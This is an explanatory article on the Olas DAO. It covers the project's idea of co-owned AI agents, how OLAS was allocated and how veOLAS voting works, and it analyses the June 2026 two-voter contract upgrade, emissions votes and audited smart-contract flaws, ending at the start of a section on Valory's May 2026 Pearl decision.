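# Olas DAO governance, veOLAS voting and the idea of co-owned AI

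## What Olas is and what it means by co-owned AI

Olas, formerly Autonolas, is a crypto protocol, a set of shared programs through which people can run AI agents, hire them and earn from them. Holders of its token, OLAS, can lock their tokens for a period to get votes on how the protocol is run. Valory, a Swiss company that co-founded Olas and builds most of its software, describes this as a way to achieve "co-owned AI", in which the public owns AI systems instead of renting them from a few large companies.

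A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Tokens are units on that record that people can hold, trade or spend. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold funds. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by vote, using smart contracts that record the votes and can carry out the decisions. An agent is software that uses AI models or rules to act for its owner. Agents on Olas usually have their own crypto wallets, so they can pay and receive money without asking the owner each time.

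### Founding, token sale and first division of OLAS

The project grew out of a weakness in DAOs. Their smart contracts cannot run continuously, do heavy computation or read data from outside their own blockchain. A DAO that wants to rebalance its investments every hour therefore has to rely on a server and whoever runs it. The Autonolas whitepaper, published in early 2023, describes most DAOs as neither autonomous nor decentralized. It proposes agents that run continuously outside the blockchain and use the blockchain to secure the results.

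David Minarsch, who has a doctorate from Cambridge and a background in game theory, spent two years building such agents at the crypto company Fetch.ai before co-founding Valory in 2021. Valory's first customers were DAOs, but Minarsch conceded in *Pearl, prediction markets and the long tail of AI liquidity*, a March 2026 interview with crypto.news, that this business never really took off. When usable language models such as ChatGPT arrived, Valory turned to consumers and built Pearl, a desktop app for running agents that users own.

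Valory and others set up the Olas DAO in 2022 with about 50 participants, who contributed software, products or money, according to *Valory*, an interview with Minarsch (Chowdhry, 2024). The public could buy in a year later, when the project sold OLAS for a week in July 2023 through a liquidity bootstrapping pool, an automated market whose price falls over time unless demand supports it. According to the Olas timeline, the sale consisted of 393 swaps worth $1.2 million in total and left 149 holders with 14.84 million OLAS, about 1.5% of the network. That is an average of nearly 100,000 OLAS each. By the end of the year, OLAS had about 11,500 holders on Ethereum, the blockchain where the token started.

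Most of the supply was allocated before that sale. The whitepaper caps OLAS at one billion tokens for the first ten years and caps growth at 2% a year after that. It divides the billion as follows:

| Recipient | Share | OLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members of the DAO | 32.65% | 326.5 million |
| Valory, to maintain and develop the protocol | 10% | 100 million |
| DAO treasury | 10% | 100 million |
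| Rewards for developers and "bonders", issued over ten years | 47.35% | 473.5 million |

Bonders supply funds to the token's trading pools and sell their stake in those pools to the protocol for discounted OLAS. *Autonolas Tokenomics v1* (Moscatiello, Minarsch and Galindo) gives the same percentages, though it labels Valory's tenth a "development reserve". It adds that the founding members' tokens began locked and were to unlock over four years.

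Olas aims to spread ownership, but its token was more concentrated at the outset than the percentages show, because the rewards in the last row did not exist yet. The protocol was to create them over a decade. Of the 526.5 million OLAS that did exist, founding members had 62%, Valory had 19%, and the treasury held the remaining 19%. The founding members' allocation was 22 times what the public bought in July 2023. The first two rows may overlap, since the Olas timeline describes a "David M", evidently Minarsch, as a founding member. Trading, new issuance and burns have since changed these shares.

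### The argument for co-ownership

AI keeps getting stronger, and laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are building agents that they hope will run more and more of ordinary life. The case for co-owned AI starts with the forecast that, if nothing checks this, the best AI will end up "owned by the few and rented by the many", in the words of the Olas home page. Minarsch told Chowdhry that this worry became widespread with the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, which he thinks showed everyone the danger of central control.

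*The Case for User-Owned AI*, an essay from inside Olas dating from about May 2025, argues that renting AI is bad for users because the provider picks the model, decides what it may do and can take it away. The provider can also keep customers' data and tilt answers towards whoever pays, much as search engines favour paid placements. The essay also cites Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which cut off thousands of people overnight. The ban is a poor example, because it arose from a privacy dispute and not from a provider taking advantage of its customers, but it does show how exposed people are when they rely on one service.

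The essay concedes that renting is probably fine for help with emails, but its main concern is software that spends money and makes decisions for people. It argues that someone who owns such an agent knows which model it uses and can switch models, pause the agent, copy it or move it to a different machine without a gatekeeper's permission.

Users run agents through Pearl, while businesses offer other agents for hire on the Mech Marketplace, where agents buy services from one another. More user-owned agents mean more demand for hired ones, which should attract better services and so more users. Both sides need OLAS to take part. In principle, the income that a platform company would have kept goes instead to agent owners, sellers of services and, if demand lifts the price, holders of the token. Owners also bear any losses, and it is unclear how much income there is to share. Minarsch told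 crypto.news that agents trading on the betting site Polymarket had done two to three times as well as human traders, but that as a fleet they had yet to break even.

Academics outside the project support part of the argument. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar also want agents that answer to their users, because agents controlled by platforms would entrench the companies that already dominate. But they say this also requires public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open standards for safety and for agents to work together, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Olas can plausibly contribute to the open standards, but a token protocol has no obvious way to deliver the regulation. The need for models is a problem for the whole argument for co-owned AI, because it starts with who owns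 the best AI and ends with who owns the agents that use it.

### Three arrangements under one name

"Co-owned" covers at least three different things in the material that Olas and Valory have published.

One meaning of co-owned AI is that a person owns an agent. Polystrat, which Olas announced in February 2026 in *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot*, is a typical case. The user installs Pearl, puts money into the agent's wallet and leaves it to bet. The user then controls the wallet, has a running copy of open-source code and can see everything the agent does. Olas' *Introducing Pearl v1* (2025) likens this to "owning the algorithm itself", which is an overstatement because anybody may copy the code. The ownership isn't joint either, as the same announcement promises powerful AI that is "yours and yours only". Some outside companies are still involved,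 since Pearl uses Transak for card payments and Web3Auth for recovering a wallet through a Google or Apple account, although owners can set up their own backup wallet instead of using Web3Auth.

An older meaning is a group running one agent service together. Moscatiello and colleagues have this in mind when they write of "co-owned and co-operated AI". An early Olas price feed shows how it works:

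1. Several agents, which can belong to different operators, each collect the price of bitcoin from a number of exchanges and data sites.
2. They compare results and settle on one figure, using a small temporary blockchain that they maintain among themselves.
3. One agent publishes the agreed figure on a public blockchain, where smart contracts can use it.

An operator acting alone cannot insert a false price, because the type of consensus software Olas adopted keeps working as long as fewer than a third of the participants fail or cheat.

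Centaurs, a Valory service from 2023, came closer to what most people would mean by co-owning an AI. A group could set up a "co-owned AI DAO" by talking to a chatbot, build a shared memory for it, and publish posts by people or AI through a Twitter account the group controlled together. El Collectooorr, an agent that buys digital collectibles, is a weaker example. According to Olas' *The 2021 Origin Story* (2025), it began as a single agent and became a "four-agent DAO" in 2022. But four agents need not have four owners. The protocol has separate roles for the service owner, who specifies and manages the service, and the operators, who run the agents, so several parties can run a service that only one of them, or none of them, owns.

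Finally, token holders govern the protocol itself, which belongs to no single agent owner. Those who lock OLAS receive veOLAS, voting power that they cannot sell. They can vote on the common smart contracts, the treasury and how the protocol distributes new tokens. These votes give them no control over other people's agents, and the whitepaper disclaims any control over the services that the protocol coordinates. Likewise, the owner of a Polystrat agent has no vote on the protocol without also locking OLAS.

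The DAO can also own a service outright, in which case the last two meanings both apply. Outside developers write the code for this "protocol-owned service", outside operators run it, and profits go back to the protocol. The first was Contribute, which awards points to people who help the Olas community. Protocol-owned services are probably the fullest version of co-owned AI in the project's design, but they have little to do with the app that Olas now offers consumers.

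Voters in this system are also investors. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes tokens like OLAS as currency, incentive and investment. It puts the market value of OLAS at about $10 million, compared with $500 million to $800 million for Virtuals, another agent project. The whitepaper treats the investment motive as a strength, arguing that people with locked tokens will want the protocol to be useful. That is often true, but a holder who wants a higher token price can disagree with a user who wants a cheap, dependable agent, and only the holder has a vote.

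The emphasis has moved from groups to individuals. In 2024, Valory's stated mission was to let communities, organizations and even countries co-own AI systems. The project simplified its public message on June 30, 2025, and in a post a few days later Olas (2025) told newcomers that they did not need to become DAO contributors or learn how the DAO works. By then, a person could count as a co-owner of AI without any say over what other people owned.

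### Who supplies the models

None of these arrangements includes ownership of the underlying AI models. A Pearl user owns an agent that uses a model, a group like those on Centaurs controls an account and a shared memory, and veOLAS holders govern contracts and a treasury.

*The Case for User-Owned AI* describes Pearl's agents as running on open-source models, which an owner could in principle download and keep. But Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) says one of those agents made better decisions over the previous year partly because of GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI. The same post mentions a payment system that lets the agent buy access to language models and other outside services. So the essay's description does not hold for every Pearl agent.

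The dependence can also be indirect. Many Olas agents send their harder questions to "mechs", agents for hire on the Mech Marketplace. The user's agent posts a request on a blockchain with a small payment. A mech does the work off the blockchain, usually by querying a language model, and returns an answer. *The marketplace for AI tools*, an older page on the Olas site, explains that mechs pay for access to private services such as OpenAI's. The Olas page on prediction markets likewise says that trading agents need capital and mechs need access to AI models. The owner of a trading agent may thus be paying a mech that pays OpenAI, one of the companies the Olas home page warns about.

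Owning the agent still has value. If OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew a model, the owner would still have the wallet, the money in it and the code, and could look for a mech with a different supplier. Someone whose assistant exists only inside ChatGPT has much less to fall back on. Ownership makes it easier to switch models, provided that another good model is available and somebody maintains the software that connects to it. It gives the owner no say over how a model behaves, what it costs or who may use it.

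How much control Olas spreads therefore depends on who can vote and with how much weight, what a successful vote can change, and what an agent's owner keeps when a company behind the software changes course. Olas has a record on all three: a binding vote in June 2026, a series of votes over token rewards, and Valory's decision in May 2026 to close most of Pearl's agents to new users.

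## How a binding proposal passes: the June 2026 contract upgrade

Only two addresses voted on a binding proposal in June 2026, and their veOLAS votes were enough to pass it. The proposal replaced the contract that counts votes, set new limits on a group of trusted signers and upgraded two core programs.

### How locking turns OLAS into votes

When people lock OLAS to get veOLAS, they choose the date on which the lock ends. The design comes from Curve, a crypto exchange. Immunefi, which runs reward programs for people who find bugs in crypto software, lists Curve's locking contract as code that Olas "ported into veOLAS". In Olas terms, Curve's formula is:

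votes = OLAS locked × time remaining ÷ maximum lock

Curve sets the maximum lock at four years. Assuming Olas kept that limit, a person who locks 1,000 OLAS for four years starts with 1,000 votes. The number then falls steadily, to 750 after one year, 500 after two and 250 after three. At the end of the fourth year the votes are gone and the owner can withdraw the 1,000 OLAS. Someone who locks 1,000 OLAS for one year starts with 250 votes. Owners can keep their full number of votes only by repeatedly extending the lock.

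Locking is meant to favour people who will still hold OLAS when the results of a decision arrive. A voter who could sell the next day might approve something that pays well now and sell before the price falls. Voting power depends only on the amount locked and the time remaining, so three years already spent locked add no votes. A larger amount can also make up for a shorter lock, since 4,000 OLAS locked for one year carry the same 1,000 votes as 1,000 OLAS locked for four. According to the Autonolas whitepaper, holders cannot delegate their votes.

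### From proposal to execution

The whitepaper describes the following route for a proposal:

1. Supporters can test opinion with a poll on Snapshot, a site where people vote without paying blockchain fees. The result is not binding.
2. An address with enough veOLAS submits the proposal to GovernorOLAS, the contract that counts votes. The submission includes the exact instructions that will run if it passes.
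3. A review period follows. When it ends, GovernorOLAS records how many votes each address has.
4. Holders vote for, against or abstain. To pass, a proposal needs a majority, and the votes in favour must reach a quorum, which is a set percentage of all veOLAS.
5. The proposal enters the timelock, the contract that holds the protocol's administrative powers. After a delay, the timelock carries out the instructions.

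The whitepaper gives no numbers for any of this, including the veOLAS needed to make a proposal, and voters can change the settings later. The times and votes in Tally's *Olas Governance and Community Multisig (CM) Guard activation* (2026), the record of the June vote on a site that tracks DAO decisions, show roughly what applied:

| Setting | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review period | About 44 hours |
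| Voting period | About 66 hours |
| Quorum | No more than 978,210 votes |
| Timelock delay | No more than 6 minutes |

All but the last of these belonged to the old GovernorOLAS, and its replacement may use different ones.

The timelock delay between a proposal's approval and its execution is much shorter than the "several days" given in the whitepaper. In June, somebody queued the proposal six minutes after voting closed, and it ran six minutes after that. A delay of several days lets people who dislike a decision withdraw their money before it takes effect, and it gives programmers a last chance to catch a mistake. In June, both groups had four and a half days between the proposal's publication and the end of voting, but they had to act without knowing the result.

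The proposal ends by stating that it accords with the DAO's constitution, which members approved in mid-2023, according to Olas (2023). It links to a copy on IPFS, a file network where a document's address depends on its contents, so the text can't be changed without changing the address. GovernorOLAS only counts votes and can't check whether a proposal respects the constitution. The whitepaper's procedure has no court or reviewer to do so either, which leaves enforcement to the voters.

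### What the June proposal changed

The proposal appeared on June 10 and bundled seven changes. The biggest transferred control of the timelock from the old GovernorOLAS contract to a new one. The timelock owns the protocol's main contracts, so anyone who can schedule and execute actions through it controls them. It has separate roles for scheduling actions, executing them, cancelling them and deciding who holds each role, and the proposal moved all of these to the new contract. Nobody can edit GovernorOLAS once it is running, so it had to be replaced, and the old contract processed the vote to do so.

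The proposal also upgraded Tokenomics, which calculates how the protocol distributes OLAS, and ServiceManager, which registers agent services on Ethereum and six other blockchains. Both sit behind proxies, which are contracts with a fixed address that forward requests to replaceable code. Most other Olas contracts are immutable, according to Immunefi. The new versions include fixes that followed an audit, probably the one that began in January on Code4rena, a platform where independent researchers compete to find bugs (Code4rena, 2026). The rest of the proposal connected new payment contracts on the Celo blockchain to the Mech Marketplace and set new limits on the community multisig, a wallet that several trusted people control.

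Voters had to accept or reject the whole package, so a holder who wanted the security fixes but objected to the new limits on the multisig could not vote for the fixes alone.

The vote also came late in the process. According to the proposal text, developers had already deployed the new GovernorOLAS and the multisig's new guard under pull request 199, a code change submitted for review on GitHub. The governance code sits in Valory's GitHub account. The proposal mentions no earlier Snapshot poll, so any discussion may have taken place mainly among people who read code. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, has complained of something similar across DAOs. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) quotes him as writing that governance turned out to be "almost everywhere else but the [block]chain".

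### Two addresses and 978,210 votes

Two addresses cast 978,210 votes, all in favour. One person could control both addresses, or either could be a wallet shared by a group. Lopsided results are normal in DAOs. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, describe support in DAO votes as "strikingly concentrated".

Tally shows a quorum of 7.22 million votes, more than seven times what the proposal received. By that figure, the proposal should have failed. But under the whitepaper's rules, GovernorOLAS sends a proposal to the timelock only after it reaches quorum, and this one went through. The contract must therefore have applied a quorum of 978,210 votes or fewer, and the number on Tally either is wrong for this vote or measures something else.

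The gap is unexplained, but Tally may have been showing an old figure. Quorum is a percentage of all veOLAS, and the total shrinks as locks run down unless people renew them. Bannon (2026), in *Autonolas Price Hits $0.0266 on Exchanges (OLAS)*, dates the protocol's start to June 29, 2022. A four-year lock from that day would have had about two and a half weeks left when GovernorOLAS recorded voting weights, and would have lost almost 99% of its votes. If early members locked a lot of OLAS and few renewed, the real quorum could have dropped below a million without Tally's number changing. In that case, Olas would also become easier to control as its early backers' locks expire.

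Tally does not give the total amount of veOLAS, so the winners' share of it is known only to be at least the quorum percentage. If one vote requires at least one locked OLAS, as under Curve's formula, the two addresses had locked at least 978,210 OLAS, or 0.2% of the 473.7 million in existence. That comes to about $26,000 at $0.0266 each, the price Bannon reported on July 27, six weeks after the vote. If their locks had only a year left, the same votes would have required 3.9 million OLAS, worth about $104,000.

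Someone with $26,000 could not necessarily take over Olas. A buyer would have to lock the tokens for four years to get that many votes. Only about $81,000 worth of OLAS traded on the day of that price, so a purchase this large could push the price up. Other holders could also vote against the buyer's proposal, though nobody voted against the one in June.

### What the community multisig can do without a vote

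The community multisig can make some decisions without a vote, once enough of its signers approve a transaction. The whitepaper calls the signers "a set of trusted actors" and does not name them. Their role is to handle emergencies when four and a half days would be too long to wait, such as a bug that attackers are already exploiting.

The multisig gets its power from the timelock, which can be controlled from more than one source. GovernorOLAS builds on code from OpenZeppelin, which offers a timelock that allows other proposers and executors alongside the voting contract. Code4rena's *Olas Findings & Analysis Report* (2024) found that the multisig held every privileged role in the timelock, which could give it unrestricted control of the protocol.

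A contract called GuardCM is supposed to prevent this. It inspects each transaction before the multisig can send it, and checks any action the multisig tries to schedule against an approved list, including instructions bound for other blockchains. It also stops the multisig from removing the guard. According to Olas's published governance code repository, the guard is meant to keep the multisig's actions reversible and in line with what the DAO wants.

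The auditors found a way around the guard. The guard stopped the multisig from running outside code only when a transaction was addressed to the timelock, so the multisig could still run code from any other contract as though it were its own, and that code could delete the guard. Code4rena rated the flaw as high severity, and an Olas developer confirmed it. Only enough signers acting together could have exploited it, but until it was fixed, they could have removed the limits the guard placed on them.

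The guard that voters installed in June 2026 comes with a short list. Without a vote, the multisig may:

- pause the treasury;
- close the programs that sell discounted OLAS to bonders;
- collect money that the protocol has taken from agent operators as penalties, on Ethereum and other networks.

The list does not include restarting the treasury, so a pause should last until voters lift it. It also does not let the multisig upgrade contracts or make grants. The listed powers are fairly narrow, and most look like ones a group of emergency trustees would need.

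The new guard may not stop the multisig's signers from cancelling a proposal that voters have approved. The guard that Code4rena audited checked what the multisig scheduled but not what it cancelled. If the new one works the same way, the signers have only six minutes to cancel. The short delay matters more for the multisig's own actions, which also pass through the timelock. The signers could pause the treasury within minutes, which is useful during a theft but leaves other members almost no time to object.

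### Whether concentrated votes are a problem

There is little data from earlier Olas votes to compare with June's turnout. Olas reported in July 2023 that members had approved the constitution and a proposal letting any member trigger OLAS payments to developers, but it gave no vote counts. Flipside's undated summary, *Autonolas Governance Analysis*, reports that 91 holders had locked 162.2 million OLAS and that a few of them held much of it. This is weak evidence, because the summary was produced with the help of an AI system and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. If the figures are even roughly right, Olas has a very small electorate as well as a low turnout.

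Other DAOs also depend on a few voters. *Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) found that in most votes at four large DAOs, Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, a small number of active voters could have swung the result. At Compound, a lending protocol, Messias found that it took an average of 2.84 voters to supply half the votes on a proposal. Two addresses deciding the June vote at Olas is therefore less strange than it sounds, but those two cast all the votes, while at Compound other voters cast the remaining half.

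Weiss reports that critics call this "decentralization theater" because a few large holders decide votes that are open to anyone. The usual reply is that routine upgrades draw few voters because there is nothing to argue about. That is plausible for the audit fixes, since a holder who trusts the developers has little reason to pay a fee to approve them. But the transfer of the timelock's powers was not routine, and it deserved more than two voters because a serious mistake in the new GovernorOLAS could have made the DAO lose control of its own protocol.

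Defenders can also point out that anyone was free to object. Olas invites holders to vote on proposals and submit their own, and a holder without a lock had about 44 hours after publication to create one before GovernorOLAS recorded the voting weights. Blocking the upgrade would have taken about as many votes as were cast in favour. But a person who locked 1,000 OLAS for four years would have had only about a thousandth of that many votes, and would have paid a fee to cast a losing vote. The lack of opposition may mean that holders agreed, trusted the developers or never heard about the vote.

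A better defence is that locking offsets concentration, and there is some evidence for it. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in *Management Science*, models a conflict between one large holder, or "whale", and many small users. The whale can push through a change that benefits itself but damages the platform. To do so, it has to buy enough tokens to win the vote, and it then loses money on them as the platform declines. A compulsory lock increases this loss because the whale can't sell before the damage shows.

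The paper then tests the model on 570 DAOs, using Snapshot votes from July 2020 to September 2024. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each voter's share, which is 1 for a single voter and near 0 for a large number of equal voters. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with deposit growth 3.9 percentage points lower the following week. DAOs with locking or similar rules grew 5.6 to 7.2 points a week faster than those without. The gap widened to between 8.4 and 9.0 points in comparisons of DAOs with similar characteristics.

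Weekly gaps that large would compound to a huge difference over a year, and locking alone is unlikely to have caused them. These DAOs typically paid extra returns for locking, which attracts deposits whether or not locking improves decisions. The study also measures growth rather than the quality of governance, and it uses Snapshot polls, whereas the June vote took place on the blockchain and took effect directly.

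Olas has both the locking that the study favours and the concentration that it warns about. With only two voters, the index for the June vote cannot be lower than 0.5. The low turnout also weakens the argument for locking. In the model, a whale needs about half of all tokens to win a simple majority vote, and a holder with that much at stake has good reason to avoid wrecking the platform. The study found that growth was slowest where the largest holder had a middling share, enough to sway votes but not enough to bear most of the damage. In June, 0.2% of all OLAS may have been enough to win, and a voter with that little would bear almost none of the harm from a bad decision, with or without a lock. The June proposal does not look like an attempt at private gain, but such an attempt would have passed just as easily if nobody else had voted.

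### Governatooorr, an AI voting delegate

Valory has built one possible remedy for low turnout, an AI agent called Governatooorr that votes on proposals for token holders who assign it their votes. Olas wrote in an update that the agent worked with Snapshot by July 2023, but did not report any vote by it in Olas' own governance.

Under the Olas whitepaper, holders cannot delegate their veOLAS, so they could not assign it to Governatooorr for a binding vote. The agent would need to lock OLAS of its own or control a wallet that holds someone else's lock, which is a lot of control to give it just so it can vote on contract upgrades.

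Olas could drop the ban, but higher turnout might not spread control. If hundreds of holders assigned their votes to a single agent, turnout would be high, but the decisions would rest with one program and whoever maintains it and supplies its model. Separate agents, each following its own owner's instructions, would come closer to the idea of co-owned AI, though each would have only the votes its owner got by locking OLAS.

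## Votes over token rewards: emissions, burns and developer pay

veOLAS holders also decide where the protocol sends much of its newly issued OLAS, known as emissions. Each voter splits their votes among programs that reward agent owners, and the size of each program's reward depends on its share of the votes. Unlike the June 2026 vote, this process has no proposal to pass or reject.

### What emissions pay for

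At first, OLAS emissions went to bonders, who received the tokens at a discount, and to developers whose code was in use, who received them as bonuses. Emissions later also funded staking, in which a contract pays OLAS to owners who deposit tokens and whose agents do enough of a specified activity. The contract checks this activity at regular intervals.

*Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent* gives two examples from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A trading agent qualifies for rewards by sending enough requests to mechs, and a market-creating agent by opening enough markets. The trading test doesn't measure profit, so an agent can earn OLAS while losing its owner's money on bets. The test also encourages the kind of activity that Olas advertises. By the end of March 2025, Olas had counted 5.25 million agent transactions, of which 3.45 million were requests to mechs.

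The argument for these rewards is that new agent businesses need start-up money. Moscatiello and colleagues expect some programs to end up earning the DAO more than they cost, and the surplus would pay for new ones. But a program that never earns more than it costs continues until voters notice and move their votes elsewhere.

Valory sponsored the early staking programs. Now anyone can create a staking contract from a template and nominate it for emissions. The creator chooses the activity test and cannot change it later, so voters know what they are funding. According to Olas' *Get agents reliably doing work for your organization*, a contract needs at least 0.5% of the votes and can receive at most 60,000 OLAS per epoch, the protocol's accounting period. That maximum was worth about $1,600 at the July 2026 price. Epochs lasted about a month in 2023 and 2024, judging by the Olas timeline.

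### How voters divide the rewards

A contract called VoteWeighting counts these votes. Olas adapted it from Curve and let anyone add a staking contract to the ballot. Olas gives voters the following procedure:

1. A voter assigns percentages of their veOLAS to one or more staking contracts. Any percentage left over goes to the Rollover Pool.
2. The vote takes effect on the next Thursday, and the voter cannot change it for 10 days.
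3. When a new epoch starts, somebody claims the rewards for each staking contract.

A vote carries over from one epoch to the next until the voter changes it or their lock runs out. OLAS that no contract receives stays available for later epochs.

The official example has two voters with equal veOLAS, here called Ann and Bob. Ann gives 90% of her votes to contract A, and Bob gives 50% of his to contract B. Since each has half the votes, A gets half of 90%, or 45%, and B gets half of 50%, or 25%. The remaining 30% goes to the Rollover Pool. If either of them has nine times as many votes as the other, the same choices give very different results:

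| | Equal votes | Ann has nine times Bob's | Bob has nine times Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 45% | 81% | 9% |
| Contract B | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| Rollover Pool | 30% | 14% | 46% |

Small voters do better in votes over rewards than on binding proposals. Ann has nine times Bob's votes, so he would lose any yes-or-no vote against her, but contract B still gets 5% of the rewards, ten times the minimum. The cap also limits Ann. If 100,000 OLAS were available, contract A's share would be 81,000, but it could receive only 60,000.

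Olas gives conflicting accounts of what happens above the 0.5% minimum. According to its guide for voters and the staking paper, rewards are divided in proportion to votes. According to its guide for people who create staking contracts, extra votes add nothing. Both accounts would be right if an epoch had at least 12 million OLAS to give out, because 0.5% of 12 million is 60,000, which is the cap. Unused OLAS accumulates, so the budget could in principle grow that large. Ann would then gain nothing by giving contract A more than the minimum, but she could fund many contracts to the limit.

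### Whether voters can reward themselves

The published rules do not stop a voter from creating a staking contract, voting for it and collecting its rewards with their own agents. Some self-interest is part of the design, since Moscatiello and colleagues invite companies and blockchains to set up programs that pay agents to use their products.

Gnosis runs a blockchain where many Olas agents operate, and it benefits from their activity. Gnosis said on its forum that it planned to lock 6 million OLAS for six months. If it locked them for veOLAS, whose maximum lock is four years, it would have started with 750,000 votes, not far below the total cast in June 2026. There is no evidence of how Gnosis voted or that it acted improperly.

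The cap does little to limit a large holder, who can back several contracts at once. Someone with 5% of the votes could get ten contracts over the minimum, with a combined cap of 600,000 OLAS per epoch, or about $16,000. The proportional rule would still limit them to about 5% of the budget. They would also need working agents that pass the activity tests, though they could write easy tests. Other voters can't block a contract by voting against it, but the owner of VoteWeighting, presumably the DAO, can remove it from the ballot.

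It is hard to tell whether any of this happens. VoteWeighting keeps its records on Ethereum, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the votes for 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is Flipside's *OLAS Staking*, another undated summary made with AI help. It attributes 123,804 of 129,382 OLAS in staking rewards on Gnosis, or 96%, to one contract, Quickstart Beta Expert. Quickstart, a tool for running agents, requires more technical skill than Pearl. The figure counts rewards rather than votes, so it could mean that voters favoured this contract or that few agents used the others. It also does not show who owned the agents.

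### Errors in counting the votes

Auditors who examined VoteWeighting in May and June 2024 found that it miscounted votes after a staking contract was removed. Votes shrink each week as locks run down, so VoteWeighting stores both the total and the rate at which it should fall. Code4rena's audit report, *Olas Findings & Analysis Report* (2024), explains that removing a contract subtracted its votes from the total but left the rate unchanged.

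Suppose contracts A and B have 1,000 votes each, and each loses 5 votes a week. If the owner removes B, the total should drop to 1,000 and then fall by 5 a week, but it falls by 10. After 50 weeks, A has 750 votes and the recorded total is 500, which gives A a share of 150%. Code4rena's judge rated the flaw high severity because it would distort the count every time a contract was removed.

Olas changed the code so that the rate is corrected as voters withdraw their votes from a removed contract. The reviewer called this "partially fixed", since some voters may withdraw late or never. It is unclear whether Olas has fixed the rest. Code4rena's *Olas audit details* (2026) did not list VoteWeighting among the contracts for review, and told researchers to assume that the DAO is trustworthy and behaves sensibly. That assumption rules out voters abusing the system to reward themselves.

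The 2024 audit found two related problems, and the reviewer confirmed that Olas fixed both. First, VoteWeighting looked back only 53 weeks, so a four-year holder who voted once could lose their influence after a year if nobody else voted for the same contract. Olas extended the period to 250 weeks. The second problem let outsiders send false reward instructions to a contract on Gnosis, which could have diverted OLAS from the programs that voters chose.

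### Changes to the supply of OLAS

Binding proposals decide how much OLAS the protocol may issue for staking, bonding and developers in the first place. Some of the larger economic plans have a number as an Autonolas Improvement Proposal, or AIP. Anyone can draft one on GitHub, where a reviewer assigns the number. Valory's *autonolas-aip* lists seven:

| AIP | Title | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triple Lock | Approved |
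| 2 | Build-A-PoSe (protocol-owned services) | In progress |
| 3 | Enhancing Autonolas Protocol Security | Implemented |
| 4 | Olas Staking | Implemented |
| 5 | Generating Revenue from Mech Marketplace | In progress |
| 6 | Buy-Back-And-Burn | Implemented |
| 7 | Ultrasound PoL (protocol-owned liquidity) | In progress |

Minarsch presented the Triple Lock in the third quarter of 2023. It combined bonding, staking and locking OLAS for votes, each meant to give people a reason to hold the token. The DAO voted that quarter to add staking and more trading pairs. In a further vote, it approved the first bonding campaign on Gnosis, as Olas announced in *New bonding products on Gnosis Chain proposed* (2023).

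By June 2024, the concern was that the protocol would issue too much OLAS too soon. ChainCatcher's *Autonolas has opened the proposal vote to "Reduce the Recent Inflation Rate"* (2024) describes a plan to cut the third year's issuance from 71.2 million OLAS to 40.4 million. The plan also called for issuing more in the fifth and sixth years, so it mostly delayed the increase. ChainCatcher reported the start of the vote but not the result.

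In late 2024, the DAO turned to raising revenue. According to its title, AIP-5 was meant to do this through the Mech Marketplace. The marketplace opened in early 2025, but the proposal is still marked as in progress on Valory's list, so it is unclear how much of the fee plan is in place. AIP-6 introduced a contract that uses other tokens the protocol has received to buy OLAS, then sends the OLAS to be burned (permanently destroyed). Anyone can trigger a purchase.

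The buying code had a serious flaw. It was supposed to compare the current price of OLAS with an average over time, so that nobody could profit by briefly distorting the price. Code4rena's *Olas Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) found that the formula cancelled itself out and always returned the current price. Attackers could push up the price, let the protocol buy at that price, then sell their OLAS immediately, leaving the protocol with less OLAS to burn. It is unclear whether or when Olas fixed this.

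The biggest known change came in early 2025. Olas reports that "community-led proposals" lowered future emissions and burned about 77.9 million unvested OLAS, which are tokens set aside for recipients who do not yet have full rights to them. The burned tokens equaled nearly 8% of the original one-billion cap and more than five times what the public bought in 2023. The burn prevented their later sale but did not reduce the amount already on the market.

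Olas does not say who proposed the burn, how many votes it received or whose tokens it destroyed. The tokens may have been buOLAS, a form of locked OLAS that the protocol uses to pay teams and can burn. Founders made a sacrifice for other holders if they gave up tokens they expected to receive, but the burn's supporters lost very little if the tokens had been set aside for people who had already left.

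### Developer bonuses

The original system paid developers according to donations. Developers registered code on the blockchain and got a share of any ether, Ethereum's currency, donated to a service that used their code. If the service's owner or the donor had enough veOLAS, the protocol also gave the developers new OLAS.

The bonuses could be large. According to a proposal to another DAO, Origin DeFi, published on Goverland, the average reward in epoch 7 was $117,000 and 17 developers had shared the rewards. If both figures refer to the same epoch, the total was about $2 million. By the second quarter of 2024, Olas was reporting 2.33 ether and 137,000 OLAS for developers so far in epoch 13.

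A developer who had written all the code in a service could game the rules by donating to it, getting the ether back and receiving new OLAS as well. The veOLAS requirement limited this to people with a stake in the protocol, but those people could also vote on the size of the bonuses. There is no evidence that anyone used this scheme.

A later vote ended the OLAS bonuses, although developers can still receive ether. Olas mentions the vote in its documentation but doesn't give a date, proposer, total or reason. Issuing fewer new tokens generally helps existing holders, so they had a motive to end the bonuses whether or not anyone was abusing them. The decision probably cost some insiders money, since Valory writes most of the software, which makes it harder to argue that insiders simply vote themselves more OLAS.

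Token holders have therefore had real power over money. Their votes added staking, destroyed tokens and ended a source of pay for developers. But they can't use these votes to give orders to a company. Sending more OLAS to a staking contract gives owners more reason to run the agent it rewards, but Valory does not have to fix that agent's bugs, assign staff to it or keep offering it in Pearl. Token holders could pass a binding proposal to pay another team from the treasury, but that team would have to agree to the work and could no longer count on OLAS bonuses for its code.

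## Valory's role and the May 2026 decision on Pearl's agents

On May 5, 2026, Valory closed three of Pearl's agents to new users. It could do this without asking token holders because it builds the app and decides which agents to offer.

### Valory's staff, money and planned foundation

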